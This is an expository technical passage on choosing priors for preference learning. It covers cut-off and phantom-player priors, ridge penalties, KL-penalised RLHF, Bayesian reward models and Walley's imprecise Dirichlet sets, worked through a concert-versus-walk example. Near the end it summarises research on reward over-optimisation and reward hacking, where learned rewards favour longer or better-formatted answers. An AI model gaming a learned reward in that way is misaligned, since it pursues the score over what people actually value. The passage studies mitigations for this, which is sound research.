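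It is also hard to tell which prior a trained model has learned. Qiu and colleagues asked two untrained models what users would prefer, before showing them any choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that users would prefer cheap, short and early flights. Gemma 2 9B mostly answered that users would have no preference, except for fewer stops. Gemma's answers had some connection with its behaviour, because it was less accurate for users whose weights were further from those answers. But its direct recommendations matched the ones implied by its stated beliefs only 46% of the time. Training raised this rate to 81% for Gemma, but only from 21% to 35% for Qwen, even though Qwen's recommendations had become much more accurate.

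The researchers also trained Gemma on versions of the Bayesian Assistant with different priors. Gemma's accuracy was 76% with the uniform prior, 71% with a prior based on its own stated expectations, and 66% with the opposite of those expectations. The uniform prior had an advantage because the test used all 624 users equally often. All three versions learned to update, but their accuracy alone doesn't show what each one assumes about a new user.

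Even exact probabilities may not settle the question after a few choices. Suppose one model's prior treats every probability of choosing the concert over the walk as equally likely. Another model's prior includes only two equally common kinds of people, those who pick the concert 79% of the time and those who pick it 21% of the time. The table shows the probability each model gives to another concert when the person has chosen only concerts so far.

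| Concerts so far | All choice probabilities equally likely | Two kinds of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 80% | 78% |
| 100 | 99% | 79% |

The two models make identical predictions until the third choice, and after that they would still recommend the concert equally often. Telling them apart would require long records, stated probabilities instead of recommendations, and people with stronger preferences than the second model allows.

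## Proper priors and sets of priors as alternatives

If a person chooses the concert (A) over the walk (B) on all five evenings, an agent with a flat, unbounded prior on the utility difference $x$ has no posterior. The designer can get one by restricting the prior to a bounded range, adding imaginary choices to the data or using a normal prior, or can let the agent work with many priors at once. Each option requires at least one number that can't be determined from the five choices.

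### Cutting off the flat prior

When the designer cuts the prior off at $-R$ and $R$, the mean utility difference is about $R/2$, but for normally distributed ratings the same cut-off hardly matters once $R$ is large. *Approximation of improper priors*, by Christèle Bioche and Pierre Druilhet, explains why the two cases differ. It defines a sequence of priors $\pi_n$ as approaching a prior $\pi$ if there are positive constants $a_n$, which cancel from the posterior, such that $a_n\pi_n$ approaches $\pi$ on every bounded region.

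They prove that cut-offs can approximate any improper prior in this way. The limit is unique up to a constant factor and doesn't depend on the parameterisation. If the formal posterior is proper, the posteriors from the cut-off priors converge to it, which is why the cut-off hardly matters after five concerts and one walk. But when proper priors approach an improper one, the probability they give to any bounded region goes to zero. Only the data can keep the region's posterior probability from going to zero too, and five concerts with no walks don't do so.

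For identical choices, the paper uses beta priors on the choice probability, with both parameters set to $1/n$. As $n$ grows, these priors approach the flat prior on the utility difference $x$, and the predicted chance of another concert goes to 1. After five concerts, the mean utility difference is 12 for $n=10$ and 102 for $n=100$. The beta priors and the cut-off priors approach the same improper prior, but in both cases the estimated utility difference is determined by the number the designer chooses.

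A prior can be vague without having a large variance. In one of the paper's examples, the mean and variance of the prior on the strength ratio $e^x$ both shrink to zero as $n$ grows, yet the prior becomes flat in $x$ in the limit. At $n=1{,}000$, this prior puts 99.8% probability on the person preferring the walk. The limit describes only the prior's shape over moderate utility differences, not how much probability lies on each side of zero.

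*On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) warns against the "common excuse" that improper priors are acceptable because they are limits of proper ones. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié show that much can depend on how the designer takes the limit. Their example uses the weighting $1+e^x$ and a single rating with normal noise. Restricting the weighting to $[-n, n]$ or to $[-e^{2n}, n]$ gives posteriors that converge for every fixed rating. However, when the error is averaged over the ratings that the cut-off prior predicts, it vanishes only for the second interval. The first interval puts most of the probability near the upper bound, where the cut-off distorts the posterior, while the second extends so far left that most of the probability lies far from either bound.

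### Imaginary comparisons

It is easier to think about extra choices than about a bound on utility. Glickman describes two ways to add them. The first introduces a *phantom player*, a fictitious option whose utility is fixed at zero, and gives every real option one win and one loss against it, each with weight $\rho$. This multiplies the likelihood by

$$\prod_j\big[F(u_j)\,(1-F(u_j))\big]^{\rho},\qquad F(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

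With $\rho=1$, each factor is the derivative of $F$, so it integrates to one. It is the density of the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. Adding the phantom comparisons is therefore the same as giving each utility an independent logistic prior.

For the five concerts, the most probable utilities are $\ln 3$ for the concert and $-\ln 3$ for the walk. With these utilities, the concert beats the walk with probability 90% and the phantom with probability 75%. The concert's expected number of wins is $5\times0.9+2\times0.75=6$, which matches its five real wins plus one imaginary win. Ford's condition holds for any data because every option has both beaten the phantom and lost to it. Fixing the phantom's utility at zero also determines the additive constant.

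The second method adds $\delta$ wins in each direction between every pair of real options. With two options, this gives the beta priors again. Setting $\delta=1/2$ gives the Jeffreys prior, and $\delta=1$ gives the prior that is flat in the choice probability.

Glickman suggests setting $\delta$ by asking what the agent should predict after seeing one option win once. If the answer is $q$, then $\delta=(1-q)/(2q-1)$. A designer who says 75% gets $\delta=1/2$, and the prediction after five concerts is 92%. One who says 99% gets $\delta=1/98$ and a prediction of 99.8%. The designer still has to choose, but most people could answer this question about behaviour, and records of other people's choices can help.

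The two methods differ when the designer lists an option that nobody has compared. If $\delta=1$ and the designer adds an early night (C), the imaginary games against C bring the estimates for the concert and the walk closer together, and the estimated chance of choosing the concert over the walk falls from 86% to 81%. The method with imaginary games between options therefore fails Whelan's requirement that uncompared options make no difference. The phantom-player method meets it, because C's only games are against the phantom.

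### Normal priors

The most common proper prior gives each utility an independent normal distribution centred on zero. In maximum-likelihood terms, this is a *ridge penalty*, which subtracts $\lambda\sum_j u_j^2$ from the log-likelihood. Near zero, the phantom player is almost equivalent to a ridge penalty with $\lambda=\rho/4$, or a normal prior with variance $2/\rho$. Far from zero, the phantom's penalty grows linearly and the ridge penalty quadratically, so the normal prior pulls extreme preferences toward zero more strongly. If the person chose the concert over a walk 1,000 times in a row, the estimated chance of choosing a walk would be 0.09% with one phantom win and one phantom loss per option, and 0.16% with the matching normal prior.

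After five concerts, the width of the prior matters much more than its shape. The table gives averages over the whole posterior.

| Prior | Mean utility difference | Chance of another concert |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in $x$ between $-10$ and 10 | 5.9 | 97.5% |
| Flat in $x$ between $-100$ and 100 | 51 | 99.8% |
| One phantom win and loss for each option | 3.0 | 90% |
| One imaginary win in each direction | 2.3 | 86% |
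| Normal in $x$, standard deviation 2 | 2.4 | 88% |
| Normal in $x$, standard deviation 10 | 9.3 | 98% |

Glickman compared the methods on all 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball regular season. For each method, he chose the penalty strength by ten-fold cross-validation, fitting the model to nine tenths of the games, scoring its predictions on the rest, and repeating this for each tenth. The selected phantom weight was 40, which gives each team the equivalent of 80 imaginary games in addition to its 162 real ones.

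| Method | Gap between Milwaukee and Colorado |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.365 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.820 |
| Imaginary games between every pair | 0.907 |
| Phantom player | 0.887 |

The estimated probability that Milwaukee beats Colorado is 80% without a penalty and 71% with the phantom player. The three penalised methods agree closely, but baseball is an easy case because estimates exist even without a penalty. Glickman cautions that cross-validation may be unstable when the data are sparse or highly separated. It fails outright with five concerts and no walks. Every held-out evening is a concert, as are the four used to predict it, so the weakest penalty tried always scores best. The designer has to set the penalty's strength using other people's choices or judgment.

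### Staying close to a reference model

Designers of language models often use a penalty on behaviour instead of a prior on utilities. They train the model to earn a high reward $r$ while staying close to a fixed reference model $\pi_0$, by maximising

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\tau\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities $\pi$ have moved from $\pi_0$. The solution is

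$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\tau}.$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and $e^{r/\tau}$ as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued for this interpretation in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (2022).

The prior here is over answers the model might give, not over hypotheses about what a person values. If the reward is the same for every answer, the trained model behaves exactly like the reference model. The penalty therefore makes the reference model's behavior the default. This is sensible if that behavior is good and the learned reward is unreliable for unusual answers. But an answer can be rare because few people think of it, rather than because it is bad.

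Suppose the reference model recommends the walk 90% of the time, and the agent has learned a utility difference of $\ln 9$ in favour of the concert, as with the phantom player. With $\tau=1$, the odds of recommending the concert are $\frac19\times9=1$, so the agent recommends the walk half the time to someone who has never chosen it. With $\tau=0.1$, the odds are $\frac19\times9^{10}$, and the reference model hardly matters. More data confirming the same utility difference would not change either result. Unlike a prior over the person's values, which loses its influence as evidence accumulates, the reference model keeps its influence as long as $\tau$ is fixed.

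The penalty also does not solve the problem of an unbounded reward. As in direct preference optimisation, an infinite reward gap overrides any reference model that gives the favoured answer a positive probability. $Z$ may also be infinite even though $\pi_0$ is proper. For example, if the $k$-th answer has probability $2^{-k}$ and reward $k\tau\ln2$, every term in the sum for $Z$ is 1, so the sum diverges and no best policy exists.

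### Bayesian reward models

Several reward models from 2025 and 2026 put a proper prior on the reward itself. They can't compute the posterior exactly, so each uses an approximation.

A simple method, the *Laplace approximation*, replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak and matched to its curvature there. For the five concerts and a normal prior with standard deviation 2, the peak is at 2.1 and the approximate standard deviation is 1.2. This gives a 3.5% chance that the person prefers the walk, compared with 1.1% under the exact posterior, which is lopsided. With a flat prior, the posterior would have no peak, so the approximation could not be used.

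*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies this approximation to the roughly 500 parameters in the last layer of a reward model and uses it to choose questions. The system draws a reward function from the approximate posterior, picks the answer that scores highest, and pairs that answer with either another strong one or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain. A setting controls the balance between these two options.

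They tested this on a language model with 70 million parameters, with another model standing in for the human labellers. Averaged over three runs, the best setting predicted 59.7% of preferences correctly after 1,400 comparisons, against 56.1% with randomly chosen pairs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run. Accuracy with random pairs didn't improve with 2.5 times the data, so the larger gap may partly reflect an unlucky run.

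*RewardUQ* (2026) compared a Bayesian linear reward head, with a normal prior and a Laplace approximation, against three other ways of measuring uncertainty, including *ensembles*, which train several reward models and measure their disagreement. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the starting model mattered more than the method, and starting from a model already trained to predict rewards helped a lot. The comparison did not include training a language model on the resulting rewards.

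Comparisons leave an additive constant in the rewards undetermined, so members of an ensemble can appear to disagree when their rewards differ only by a constant. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty that pulls rewards towards zero. They also simplify the Bayesian head's curvature by treating every comparison as equally informative. Choosing the concert five times in a row then leaves as much uncertainty as five mixed choices, although the mixed choices give far more information about the size of the utility difference.

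The model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* reads example comparisons before it judges a new pair. It has a uniform prior on the probability that the labelled winner is the better answer, and a network outputs the mean and concentration of a beta distribution that approximates the posterior. Training rewards a good fit and subtracts $\lambda$ times the divergence from the prior. The paper proves that, if the network could choose its output freely for each pair, the best mean would be

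$$\frac{1+1/\lambda}{2+1/\lambda}.$$

This is what the uniform prior would give after $1/\lambda$ wins and no losses. With $\lambda=1/5$ it is 6/7, the same as for five concerts. The method divides a base value of $\lambda$, 0.1 in the main experiments, by the number of examples, so the best mean is 92% with one example and 99.7% with 32. The prior keeps the probability below 100% by an amount that depends on the designer's choice of $\lambda$.

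The researchers measured calibration by reversing a known share of the examples and checking whether the model reversed its judgments equally often. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two rates was 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the same model without the penalty. With four examples, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.28. *Over-optimisation* occurs when training raises the learned reward while the quality people care about stops improving or falls. The main evidence on this is the theorem about the best mean rather than a measurement.

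Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested over-optimisation more directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their reward is a weighted sum of non-negative features with non-negative weights. Gamma priors push most of the features and weights towards zero, so only a few features affect the reward. The approximate posterior uses Weibull distributions because they are easy to sample during training.

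With 40,000 training comparisons and a small Gemma model, accuracy on similar data rose from 68.8% to 74.2%. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. As the researchers selected answers more aggressively by reward, the ordinary model's choices agreed less with the scores of a separate "gold" reward model, while their own model's choices stayed in line with those scores.

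In a small test of 50 pairs of answers, two experts preferred a language model trained on the new reward to the original model 51% of the time, and preferred the original 31% of the time. It is hard to say how much of this preference is due to the prior, because the ordinary reward model also lacks the non-negative features. The trained models got worse on some standard benchmarks.

### Walley's sets of priors

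All these methods commit the agent to one prior. The statistician Peter Walley proposed using a set of priors and reporting the lowest and highest probabilities they produce. His 1996 *imprecise Dirichlet model* applies to problems such as predicting the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag with unknown contents.

For two options, the set contains every beta prior with parameters $st$ and $s(1-t)$, where $t$ is the prior chance of the concert and can be anything between 0 and 1. The strength $s$ is fixed. After $w$ concerts in $n$ evenings, each prior predicts another concert with probability $(w+st)/(n+s)$, so the predictions range

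$$\text{from}\quad\frac{w}{n+s}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{w+s}{n+s}.$$

| Record | $s=1$ | $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| No choices yet | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 concerts, 1 walk | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| 5 concerts, no walks | 0.83 to 1 | 0.71 to 1 |
| 100 concerts, no walks | 0.99 to 1 | 0.98 to 1 |

Before any data, the model's interval for the probability of the next choice runs from 0 to 1. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) defines prior ignorance this way, and calls the result *near*-ignorance because someone must still choose $s$. After $n$ observations the interval has width $s/(n+s)$, so $s$ controls how fast the agent learns. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) reports that Walley recommended a value of at most 2.

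A strength of $s = 2$ may be too low for records like the five concerts. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that this value learns too fast when some outcome has never occurred, and favours a range of strengths. After five concerts, the highest predicted chance of a walk falls from 100% to 29% with $s = 2$, but only to 67% if $s$ can be anything from 1 to 10.

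Utilities are harder to learn than choice probabilities. With $s=2$, the mean utility difference after five concerts is at least 1.08, but it has no upper limit, because priors with $t$ close to 1 give almost no weight to walks. The set therefore has the same difficulty as the flat prior, though it still gives a usable lower limit. If one walk is also observed, the mean lies between 0.58 and 2.45.

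### Sets that never learn

If the designer also avoided choosing $s$ by including every beta prior, the agent would learn nothing. After $n$ evenings, the set would still contain priors with $s$ a million times larger than $n$, and their predictions would remain close to $t$. Since $t$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the interval of predictions would run from 0 to 1 after any record.

Near-ignorance can also block learning about a *latent* variable, such as a person's values, which the agent observes only through imperfect measurements. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) and *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) study this problem.

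Suppose the utility difference is either 1 or $-1$, and the prior probability that it is 1 can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. Five concerts multiply the odds in favour of 1 by $e^5$, or about 148. But the set contains priors with odds of one in a million, one in a billion and so on, and no finite amount of evidence overcomes all of them. The posterior probability can therefore still be anything strictly between 0 and 1. If the designer restricts the prior probability to between 1% and 99%, the five concerts raise the lower limit to 60% and the upper limit to above 99.9%.

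When the theory of behaviour is in doubt, restricting the set of priors doesn't help the agent learn, but it makes the doubt visible. Consider again the agent that was unsure whether the person tends to choose what they value more ($\beta=1$) or less ($\beta=-1$). Suppose its prior probability of $\beta=1$ ranges from 50% to 99%. However often the person chooses the concert, the probability that they value it more stays between 50% and 99%. A single prior would replace this range with one number, making the conclusion look more certain.

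### Acting on an interval

An agent with a set of priors has a range of expected utilities for each option, so maximising expected utility may not identify a single best option. Suppose choosing what the person would choose is worth 1 and choosing anything else is worth 0, the agent has seen the person choose a concert three times and a walk once, and $s=2$. The expected utility of the concert is then between 0.50 and 0.83, and that of the walk is between 0.17 and 0.50. The concert is at least as good as the walk under every prior in the set, so the agent can choose it without a further rule.

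Suppose there is a third option, an early night that is certain to be worth 0.60. A cautious rule, *maximin*, picks the option with the best worst case, which is the early night. A rule that compares best cases picks the concert. A third rule rejects only options that some alternative beats under every prior. It rejects the walk but leaves the other two, so the agent needs another way to choose between them. If the agent serves a person, the obvious way is to ask them. After five concerts and no walks, the concert is worth at least 0.71, and all three rules choose it.

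Intervals also make the agent bet cautiously. After three concerts and one walk, the agent would buy a bet that pays 1 if the next choice is a concert for up to 0.50, and sell the same bet for no less than 0.83. All of these trades are acceptable under every prior in the set, so nobody can combine them into a Dutch book.

But an agent that uses maximin can prefer not to receive free information. Suppose Ana gets a form with one box for the concert and one for the walk, and a fair coin decides which goes on the left. The agent holds a ticket that pays 1 if the left box is the concert, so the ticket is worth 0.50. Ana ticks the option she values more, and the agent's probability that this is the concert can be anything between 0 and 1. If the agent sees a tick in the left box, the probability that the left box is the concert becomes the probability that Ana values the concert more, which could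 be anything. If the tick is in the right box, it becomes the probability that she values the walk more, which is equally uncertain. Either way, the ticket's worst-case value falls to 0. An agent that judges by the worst case at each step would therefore pay to avoid looking at the form, although by Good's theorem an agent with any single prior in the set would lose nothing by looking.
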